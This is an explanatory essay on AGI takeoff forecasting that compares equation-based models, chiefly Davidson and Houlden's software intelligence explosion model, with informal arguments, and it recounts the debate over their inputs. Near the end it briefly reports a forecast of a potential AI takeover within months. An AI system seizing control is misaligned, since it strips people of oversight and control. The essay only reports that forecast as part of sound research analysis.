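# Should Quantitative Models of AGI Takeoff Be Trusted More Than Informal Arguments?

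## What takeoff forecasts are and how the two kinds differ

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at key work, above all AI research, to far beyond it. A takeoff forecast is an estimate of how long that period will last, or of how steeply AI will improve during it. A *timelines* forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level, most often *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Someone may expect AGI soon and still expect takeoff to last decades.

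People forecast takeoff in two ways. Some write equations, put in estimated numbers and compute an answer. Others reason in words from how AI research works, from analogies such as the evolution of human intelligence, or from precedents such as the Industrial Revolution. It is hard to say whether the computed answers deserve more belief, even though they look more scientific, because nobody has yet observed a takeoff to check either kind of forecast against.

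The closest thing to an observation of takeoff is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Takeoff forecasts often concern factors of ten or more. Such forecasts have to extrapolate beyond this evidence of a roughly twofold speed-up at one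 company, whether they rely on quantitative models or informal arguments.

### Ways of measuring a takeoff

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scheme is hard to apply because someone must first define when a takeoff starts and ends.

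Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of economic tasks to when it could automate all of them. This is a takeoff of capabilities, or what AI is able to do, which Davidson separates from the takeoff of impact, which also depends on how quickly people put AI to use. Even without any sudden jump in progress, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff of under a year at about 15 percent, and of under five years at about 60 percent. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reports the central prediction as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year after that.

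The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff by economic output instead. In his "slow" takeoff, as AI Impacts quotes it, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that is much faster than recent growth, at which the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected to using economic output as the measure at all. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example of how misleading the label can be. Suppose that AI substitutes perfectly for people, human output stays constant and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output rises from equal to human output to three times as much. In the four years before that, the economy grows by about 2, 7, 20 and 50 percent, just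 short of doubling. This path is on the border of Christiano's "slow", although AI made up little more than 1 percent of output four years before the one-year doubling began.

The pace of progress can also be measured as the number of years of progress, at the old pace, that fit into one calendar year. METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly two. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses *intelligence explosion* for a larger speedup, in which years of advances happen in months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reserves the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. A person could consistently expect the first kind of explosion and think the second impossible.

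Most modellers study a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates without extra computer chips. They focus on software because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a developer can put improved AI systems back to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture.

### One idea in words and in equations

An *informal argument* uses verbal reasoning from mechanism, analogy or precedent to reach a conclusion without computing it. The best-known one about takeoff is from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design even better machines. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

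Later writers have doubted that progress must accelerate once AI can improve AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the existence of a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow progress. First, researchers make the easy discoveries first, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Second, experiments need chips and data. Third, some tasks may resist automation. Fourth, some processes take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. AI that improves AI may therefore speed progress up, or the process may fizzle out.

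A *quantitative model* is a forecast from stated equations and numerical inputs, so that anyone can change an input and recompute. Good's idea becomes one as follows. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work AI can do on a given stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas:

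dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which software improves. On the right, δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work, so twice as many researchers may make less than twice the progress. The exponent β, above 0, reflects how ideas get harder to find as software improves. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the yearly percentage improvement falls.

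Now let AI do the research. On a fixed stock of chips C, research labour equals C times A, since software that is twice as efficient does twice the work. Putting C·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and "may speed up or fizzle out" has become a contest between λ and β. If λ is larger, the growth rate rises as software improves; if β is larger, it falls. Modellers often state the contest as a single ratio, λ/β, which they call the *returns to software research*, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

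Leaving duplication aside, if r is 2, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency twice, which gives four times the AI workforce on the same chips. The next doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much work as the last, but with four times the workforce it takes half the time, and each later doubling again takes half as long as the one before. If r is one half, the workforce grows by a factor of only about 1.4 while the work doubles, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

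Cunningham and colleagues call the outcome above this threshold self-sustaining acceleration and the outcome below it fizzling out. They argue against Good that a machine that designs better machines does not guarantee an explosion, because returns may diminish too fast. This improves on the prose argument, but the algebra does not supply a value for r and covers only the first of the four frictions. The value of r can also change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which reaches a similar one-number test, adds that rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplification.

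### What a modeller has to choose

A *parameter*, such as the ratio r, is a number the modeller must supply from measurement or a guess. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those values and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress after full automation would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

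*Model structure* is the choice of equations and of what to leave out, as distinct from the parameter values. Ord has a neat example. In the equation above, any exponent over 1 sends A to infinity at a definite date. Put A·log(A) in place of the power of A, and growth still outpaces every exponential curve, yet A never becomes infinite, however long one waits. Better estimates of the exponent would not reveal this, since the difference lies in the form of the equation, and modellers favour the usual form partly because it is convenient. Ord also asks how long one trip round the loop takes, from better AI to better research and back. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, A cannot reach infinity at a finite date. (Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The hope is that the curve fits for a while.)

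A *Monte Carlo simulation* runs a model many times, with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges, to get a spread of outcomes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found a software intelligence explosion in 49 percent of runs. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to make fast progress both in doing its present research tasks with less computing and in taking over new tasks. The evidence on new tasks comes from the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they complete at a set success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. The time horizon at a 50 percent success rate has doubled every four to seven months. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

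A figure of 49 percent based on such inputs may have *apparent precision*, meaning that it is stated more exactly than the evidence supports. It means that the odds are about even if the equations and ranges are right, and Tadepalli describes an explosion as "plausible".

Many of these models also rely on *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Davidson's full report for the foundation Open Philanthropy gives the example that one computing operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, which would make the newer algorithms equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. Tadepalli instead uses the term for the research labour that a stock of chips supplies when it runs AI systems.

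### Judgements in models, quantities in prose

The two kinds of forecast overlap, because quantitative models can depend on informal estimates. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes a parameter for the ceiling on software efficiency. Davidson explained in an online discussion that the value came from asking various people how large the remaining gains might be, and agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range in the simulation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if one more unit of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual figure is around 9 percent and rising. That estimate comes from a rough calculation based on how much AI reportedly helps engineers, so the comparison with the 15 percent threshold is no more reliable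 than those reports.

Informal arguments contain many numbers that nobody has written down. Chan and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, and expect that progress would slow "dramatically". That word stands in for a value of λ, since progress would slow tenfold if λ were 1 but only twofold if it were 0.3. Some people say that human researchers will slow the process because AI lacks *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. They must likewise have some idea of how much research depends on taste. Good's "unquestionably" amounts to a claim that r stays above 1, though he wrote it thirty years before Jones wrote the equation.

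Some works are hybrids. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, recasts prose arguments as a diagram in which disputed claims feed into outcomes such as the speed of economic growth. The diagram computes these outcomes, but from coarse inputs. One is the number of breakthroughs that human-level AI still needs, where "few" means up to nine and "intermediate" means ten to a hundred. The same diagram can represent the views of the economist Robin Hanson, who expects an economy that doubles every few weeks or months without an intelligence explosion, and of a sceptic who expects doublings to take years or longer. The two kinds of forecast differ in degree, according to how easily a second person can change an assumption and see what follows.

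The main works, by date:

- 1965, argument: I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*
- 1985, model: Ray Solomonoff, *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*
- 2013, argument: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*
- 2014, argument: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*
- 2017, argument: François Chollet, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*
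- 2018, argument: Paul Christiano, *Takeoff Speeds*
- 2023, model: Davidson, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*
- 2025, model: Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*
- 2025, model: the AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*
- 2026, models: Ord, Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli

### What it means to trust a forecast

People who argue over whether to trust a model often mean different things by trust. In the strongest sense, trusting Tadepalli's model means believing its output, that the chance of a software intelligence explosion is 49 percent. This also commits the reader to accepting the model's structure and every range in it.

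A reader might instead give the result some weight. Someone who had put the chance at 10 percent could move to 20 after working through the paper, and someone at 90 could come down a little. Forecasters who build models do something similar when they publish an *all-things-considered forecast*, which is their final view after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. Defenders and critics of takeoff models mostly disagree about how much weight to give the models' results.

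A reader might instead set the number aside and use the model to organise thought, as Tadepalli recommends. In the model, learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. None of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Someone who thinks the 49 percent figure is worthless can still conclude that researchers should measure efficiency better.

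Even that conclusion requires some trust in the model's structure, because the ranking covers only the uncertainties the model contains. Tadepalli acknowledges leaving out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments holds research back, so no number of simulation runs could have put that shortage in the ranking. It is second on Chan and colleagues' plain-language list of frictions.

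## One takeoff model worked through, and the dispute over its inputs

Unlike Tadepalli, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden included the shortage of chips for experiments in their model, which they published in August 2025 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The model is worth working through in full because it has only four lines of code and four inputs, far fewer than the AI Futures Model of the same year. Anyone with a calculator can run it and trace each result to an input.

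Forethought's earlier paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argued that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden ask how large the acceleration would be. Their model starts when a company deploys AI that can do all of its research, which they call ASARA. It can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able systems that each think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They assume that from then on the company adds no chips and nobody pauses the work to understand it, make it safe or check its legal risks.

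### The equations

Let S be the level of AI software, which here covers algorithms, data, fine-tuning and every other source of progress except chips. Software doubles when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips would. The model starts from three equations:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L = d · S

The first equation is Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, but it replaces researchers with a broader research input, R. As before, λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. The second equation makes R a blend of cognitive labour, L, and a fixed stock of chips for experiments, C. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is labour's share in the blend, so doubling labour alone multiplies R by 2^α. The third equation completes the feedback loop by again making labour proportional to software.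 The constants a, b, c and d only convert units, and the initial growth rate fixes them collectively.

The form of the second equation matters because under it, extra labour can always make up for missing chips, though each missing chip takes more labour to replace than the last (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If research needed labour and chips in fixed proportions, extra labour would soon add nothing without more chips.

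Putting the third equation into the second, the second into the first, and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

g = K · S^(λα−β)

K collects everything that stays constant, including the chips. The time software takes to double is inversely proportional to g, so each doubling of S multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−λα). Davidson and Houlden rewrite this exponent with two quantities that are easier to estimate, p = λα and r = λα/β. Since β equals p/r, the exponent β − λα equals p/r − p, and the rule becomes

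next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The exponent is positive when r is below 1, zero when r is 1, and negative when r is above 1, so the threshold between speeding up and slowing down is again 1. The size of the change from one doubling to the next depends on p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour suddenly doubles.

This r is the ratio λ/β multiplied by α, which makes it smaller, because labour grows with software while chips for experiments do not. The paper's central values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which give a p of 0.3 and an r of 1.2. With labour as the only input, the same λ and β would give an r of 2.4.

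With r fixed above 1, software would again become infinite on a definite date, since the doubling times have a finite sum. Davidson and Houlden prevent this with a ceiling. Let D be the number of doublings between the starting point and the best software possible. They subtract r(0)/D from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. The whole model is then

software(i+1) = 2 × software(i)

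time(i+1) = time(i) + doubling time(i)

doubling time(i+1) = 2^(p(1/r(i) − 1)) × doubling time(i)

r(i+1) = r(i) − r(0)/D

The fourth line is a stipulation with a large effect. It makes r fall from the start and pass 1 when software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r(0) of the doublings to the ceiling. Progress therefore accelerates for only the first sixth of those doublings if r starts at 1.2, and for the first half if r starts at 2. The paper acknowledges that the stipulation could be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen while software is still far from the ceiling, perhaps because large gains require huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

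### Six runs by hand

The paper gives its results in "years of progress", meaning years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, from chips and software together. To convert these years into software doublings, it first assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates a doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to allow for improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because more efficient training also produces more capable AI. The paper also assumes that software has supplied half of recent progress, so one year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. Three years of progress are therefore 24 doublings, and ten years are 80. The paper's nearest ceiling is six years of progress away, or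 48 doublings, and its farthest is sixteen years away, or 128 doublings.

The paper's median speed-up of eight times cuts the three-month doubling time to 0.375 months, or about eleven days, for the first doubling. If p is 0.3, r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 48 doublings away, the rule multiplies the doubling time by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the second doubling takes 0.362 months. Meanwhile r drops by 1.2/48 to 1.175, and the third doubling takes 0.351 months. The doublings keep getting shorter until r reaches 1 after eight of them, when each takes about ten days, and then they lengthen. Software doubles 24 times in the first 9.3 months and 27 times in the full year, and those 27 doublings equal 3.4 years of progress.

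The table shows progress in the first year for three starting values of r and the two ceilings. The last column assumes no ceiling and a constant r.

| r at the start | Ceiling 6 years away | Ceiling 16 years away | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 years | 5.1 years | infinite after 11 months |
| 2 | 5.5 years | 13.5 years | infinite after 4 months |

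The ceiling hardly matters if r starts at 0.7, because progress slows long before software gets near it, but it determines nearly the whole result if r starts at 2. Even at the central value of 1.2, the model would predict infinite software progress within a year if it had no ceiling.

In the run with an r of 2 and the far ceiling, the equations also produce a pace far outside engineering experience. At its fastest, software doubles about every four and a half hours, while training runs today can take months. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which companies use some of their software gains to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The main results changed by at most two percentage points. But the variant sets no minimum length for a training run, so it tests the effect of diverting gains to shorter training while assuming that companies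 can keep shortening it.

### Where the inputs come from

Davidson and Houlden gathered several estimates of the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers guessed that ASARA would speed up overall progress by a factor of 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5, which corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software if software accounts for half of progress. When the researchers instead estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the result was a 28-fold speed-up in software. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, estimated a factor of 21, based on interviews with researchers who expected to progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the chips. Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives 15, since 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and 30 times the thinking speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

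The model's range runs from 2 to 32, with a median of 8, below all four figures. Davidson and Houlden chose low values deliberately, because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest discoveries by the time ASARA arrives. The agreement among the four figures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three come from asking small numbers of researchers to imagine a situation none of them has seen, and the fourth comes from assumed values of α and λ. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for λ, and they let p vary from 0.15 to 0.6.

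The range for r is better supported, because researchers can compare growth in research effort with growth in efficiency. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, and then adjust it.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields abler AI (× 2) | 2.8 |
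| Software also improves after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 is based on data. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI, measuring at a fixed level of ability, found 16. Most of the other steps involve a good deal of judgement. The upward steps nearly triple the estimate and the downward steps cut it by more than a factor of three. The final 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because these steps roughly cancel. The paper's range extends a factor of three either way, from 0.4 to 3.6.

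The doubling in the second row drew a good objection in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong. The doubling treats a cleverer AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could do in a month what a superintelligent one could. Davidson replied that the model needs only the value of each small step up in ability, and assumes that later steps help as much as the first. He added that the model makes two unrealistic assumptions here, which he hoped roughly cancel out. He found that the median inputs imply that ten times the effective training compute would make researchers progress four times as fast. A separate calculation from survey answers gave 2.2 times.

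*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* goes further and argues that estimates of r rest on weak data and misspecified models. Those estimates give a substantial probability that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The post calls this evidence suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments instead of further argument.

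The last input is the distance to the ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden estimate in two stages. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of human learning take about 10^24 operations. They suppose a company trains ASARA with 10^28 operations, which would make its training four orders of magnitude less efficient than a human's. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

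The second stage runs from human learning to the best learning possible. The paper lists ways to improve on the brain and gives each a range:

- far more data for a network of the brain's size, 10 to 100,000 times
- better data, 3 to 300 times
- freedom from biological constraints such as slow signals, 3 to 100 times
- fundamental improvements in the learning algorithm, 3 to 30 times
- direct communication between copies, 3 to 10 times

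With two smaller items included, multiplying the low estimates gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high estimates gives 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the high figure to 10 because they thought 14 was extremely high and suspected some double counting. Adding the two stages gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so they count this as 6 to 16 years of progress.

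The first version of the paper gave the product of the high ends as twelve orders of magnitude. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter, added them up and got fourteen. Davidson made this hundredfold correction but left the model's figure at ten, because the authors had set that figure by judgement.

### The results

Davidson and Houlden drew the speed-up, r and p from log-uniform distributions, which make a speed-up between 2 and 4 as likely as one between 16 and 32. They drew the distance to the ceiling from a uniform distribution. At least three years of progress fitted into one year in 57 percent of the runs, and at least ten years did in 18 percent. For a period of four months, the figures were 41 and 12 percent. In the paper's summary, they round these to about 60, 20, 40 and 10 percent and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

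Three years of progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and it corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. According to a rough calculation in the paper, the model gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*.

Finnveden worked out where the two main percentages come from. If r stays at 1, three years of progress fit into one year whenever the initial speed-up exceeds 6. Under the chosen range, the chance of that is 60 percent, and the chance that r starts above 1 is 58 percent. A high initial speed-up can make up for a low r, and vice versa. If we ignore the ceiling and keep p at 0.3, fitting three years into one requires an r of about 2.6 with an initial speed-up of 2, but only 0.9 with a speed-up of 8 and about 0.65 with a speed-up of 32. Since each input is slightly more likely than not to be favourable, we should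 expect an answer slightly better than even.

The model produces ten years of progress only if the returns are good enough for acceleration to continue and the ceiling is more than ten years away. The second condition has a probability of exactly 60 percent, because ten lies four tenths of the way from 6 to 16. Multiplying two chances of about 0.6 gives roughly a third, and Finnveden got 33 percent when he ran the model with r constant up to the ceiling. The gradual fall in r lowers this to about 20 percent. One of the two factors in the result is therefore the authors' guess about the limits of software.

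The paper describes the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" whose exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", and it calls the ceiling the most uncertain input. The authors put more faith in the looser conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster, and could potentially be more than 10 times faster, but will not be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. They also mention that the model ignores growth in chips, which makes it conservative, and assumes that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past.

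In the discussion, a commenter raised another weakness. Much recent progress came from using up existing text, including the internet and most books, and automated researchers cannot find a second internet. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of the model, and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. AI systems would have to generate their own data, though with abundant labour they might produce material better suited to teaching practical skills. The commenter said this omission greatly limited how far the model could change their mind. Widening the ranges does not fix it, because the equations have no separate term for data.

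### The argument over the ceiling

The longest exchange in the same discussion began when a critic called the model "far more detailed than its inputs are known". The critic questioned the range of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements in the brain's learning algorithm, asking why the figure could not be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain it.

Davidson answered that the model itself was not detailed. It was four lines of code, and the paper was long because it examined each input from several angles. He conceded almost all of the criticism of the range, however. He called this part of the estimate "especially ungrounded", since it came from the guesses mentioned earlier, which he had asked other people to review. He had included fundamental improvements because a reviewer pointed out that there might be some, and leaving them out would have biased the answer downwards.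 He granted that a wider range would have given more probability to very dramatic explosions. He thought this was no flaw in the model, because the limits of software are very uncertain, which makes the size of an explosion uncertain too, and the model represents that connection.

The critic then restated the complaint that simple equations do not help if the process of choosing their inputs looks far more rigorous than it is. The paper runs to forty pages, with a Monte Carlo simulation and a growth model from economics, but several of its inputs come from asking a handful of people to guess. Many readers interested in takeoff will never spend hours studying it, and the critic feared that they would mistake its formality for evidence. (Experiments can test whether readers do react this way.) The critic also objected that the paper had promised to forecast "exactly" how dramatic the explosion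 would be, and saw no evidence in it, "not even informal argument", about the limits that determine the explosion's size.

Davidson removed the word "exactly" and added warnings that guesswork had significantly influenced the results. He rejected the claim that the paper contained no evidence on the size of an explosion, and listed five pieces:

1. The data on r make it quite plausible that r is already below 1, in which case an explosion would soon fade.
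2. Ten years of progress require about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, more than many fields of technology have ever achieved.
3. The gap between ASARA's training and human learning can be estimated, and it might have turned out much larger or much smaller.
4. For some gains beyond the brain, such as more data, a reader can see roughly where the number comes from.
5. For the rest, knowledgeable people guessed, and the guesses carry some signal. They might have found no large improvements, and they found several.

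The list answers the charge of "no evidence", but it is uneven. The first item concerns r and has no bearing on the ceiling. The second weakened during the discussion. The paper had noted that the largest gain Epoch AI could confirm was about two orders of magnitude, for models as capable as GPT-2. Finnveden replied that this measures how little computing is needed to reach a fixed level of ability, whereas the ceiling concerns how much ability one can get from a fixed amount of computing, where there may be far more room. He also mentioned that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson agreed that Finnveden's first point weakened the case against a distant ceiling.

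The other three items mostly show that there is room for improvement, and give little evidence of where it ends. For example, scaling rules for language models suggest that a network the size of the brain should learn from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and Tamay Besiroglu calculated a possible gain of 4.5 orders of magnitude. If those rules apply to brains, which the paper treats as uncertain, this is a reason to put the ceiling well above human learning, but not a reason to think that some other factor is 30 rather than 3 million. Davidson conceded that little in the paper would change the mind of someone already convinced that one of the factors is enormous.

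Davidson also asked whether the critic thought the predictions would have been better with less detail, and which piece of reasoning he should have left out. The critic had not claimed that the detail made the predictions worse. Another commenter came closer to that claim, arguing that an output is only as accurate as its least accurate input and that a rough guess would be better with inputs like these. Davidson replied that the code helped him understand what his own best guesses implied and let other people run it with theirs.

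Davidson has the stronger argument on this point. A forecaster who skipped the equations would still need some opinion about the limits of software, and readers would find it harder to identify. The critic could ask "why not 3 million?" because the paper stated 30. But the critic is right that the whole simulation procedure lends credibility to the percentage it produces, and a reader of the summary cannot tell that the 20 percent figure depends so heavily on the least supported input.

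### Results with a much wider range for the ceiling

Allowing for a ceiling much farther away than 16 years of progress hardly changes the 60 percent chance of three years of progress in one. Finnveden found that the ceiling lowers this chance by only 5 to 10 percentage points, so removing the ceiling cannot raise the chance by more than that. Davidson raised the upper limit beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, which moves the farthest ceiling from 16 to 22 years, and the chance changed little.

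A nearer ceiling would change the three-year result more, since three years of progress are impossible if only two are left. But the evidence on the ceiling is the strongest, because human learning shows that something can learn with far less computing than the paper expects ASARA's training to take. The initial speed-up and r are more likely sources of error. Davidson and Houlden mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt an explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If they are right, the 60 percent is much too high, wherever the ceiling lies.

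The 20 percent chance of ten years of progress in one rises under other assumptions. Davidson's wider range added about ten percentage points, and without any ceiling Finnveden got about 60 percent, for ten years or any other number. Another of the paper's own variants lets AI speed up research gradually before ASARA arrives, so it starts with a higher r and a ceiling three years farther off. In that variant, the chance of three years in one is 59 percent, about the same as before, but the chance of ten rises to 32 percent. Davidson said in the discussion that this variant is probably the best version of the model, yet the paper presents its result as confirming that ten years in one is "somewhat unlikely".

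The figure could also be too high. Under the fourth line of the code, an r that starts high stays above 1 until software is close to its limits. If r starts at 4 and the ceiling is 15 orders of magnitude away, for example, progress accelerates for more than eleven of them. Davidson noted that a high r today is weak evidence that r will stay above 1 for that long.

The estimate of r also depends on the guess about the ceiling, through the last row of the table above. The deduction of 0.5 assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits. At thirty orders of magnitude, the deduction would be only about 0.2 and the median r about 1.5. With the same factor of three either way, the chance that r starts above 1 would rise from 58 percent to about 69 percent. A wider range for the ceiling should therefore raise the chance of three years in one by more than Davidson's rerun suggests,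 because the rerun left r unchanged.

The claim that progress will not be 30 times faster depends almost entirely on the model's ceiling. Thirty years of progress would require 30 orders of magnitude, and the model allows 16 at most. Replacing the critic's figure of 30 with 3 million adds five, for a total of 21, which is still too few. Three such changes would bring the total to 31. The paper lists seven factors, and most of their upper limits are guesses. Davidson and Houlden may well be right that so large a gain would take a new paradigm, but their simulation cannot support this, because their choice of range had already ruled out such a gain.

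Whatever range is assumed for the ceiling, its importance depends on r. If r starts well below 1, an eightfold speed-up gives less than two years of progress in the first year, however much better software could become. If r starts well above 1, the distance to the ceiling matters most. Davidson thought a week of research and expert interviews might substantially improve the estimate of that distance.

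## The case for giving models more weight

Davidson defended his four lines of code as a way to find out what his own best guesses implied. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) makes a similar case for modelling in general. When people ask why anyone should model, Epstein, who simulates societies on computers, likes to answer, "You are a modeler." He argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is using a model, usually an implicit one whose assumptions nobody has stated or checked for consistency. In his view, people can only choose whether to make their model explicit. When they ask whether he can validate his model, he asks whether they can validate theirs.

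This is a good reason to write a model down, but it does not show that the written model will predict better. A hidden model may draw on things the forecaster knows but cannot put into equations. Epstein himself says that models used in policy do not remove the need for judgement, and he lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build one. One reason is explanation. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, though it does not let anyone predict when or where the next will strike.

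### What modellers expect to gain

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model, has reasons more specific to AI for giving models more weight. It takes intuition seriously. It holds that any serious forecaster has to weigh verbal arguments, such as whether today's methods lack something essential, and that people who know more of the arguments judge better. But it thinks there are far too many arguments to combine in one's head. As evidence, the group points to a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. Answers also shifted a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year matching a given probability. People with a worked-out view should not be so sensitive to the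 wording.

People can also use equations to find out what they disagree about. In an online exchange in 2023, a commenter suggested to Paul Christiano that the absence of AGI so far counted somewhat in his favour and against Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of fast takeoff, since Yudkowsky had thought AGI might have arrived by then. Christiano replied that he did not know what that meant, and that he was not sure he and Yudkowsky differed on timelines. He thought the difference was that he expected weak AI systems to have a major impact and Yudkowsky expected them to have very little. He pointed out that this difference could be phrased to make Yudkowsky seem to expect AGI either sooner or later than Christiano did.

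The commenter asked Christiano to enter his own views into the interactive version of Davidson's 2023 model and publish the result. The commenter also proposed that everyone drop the old dispute over "fast" and "slow" takeoff and argue about the variables of that model or a better one. The old labels have since become less apt. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November 2026 Christiano, the leading proponent of "slow" takeoff, was predicting very rapid progress very soon and a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

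A shared model also helps critics identify the step they dispute. In the AI Futures Model, AI that surpasses every human AI researcher goes on to surpass experts in all other fields by doing more AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, singles out this step. People who expect long timelines usually dispute it because AI may need slow-to-collect data from fields outside AI research. METR found that Anthropic has sped up, but this finding concerns only AI research, so it should not change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter.

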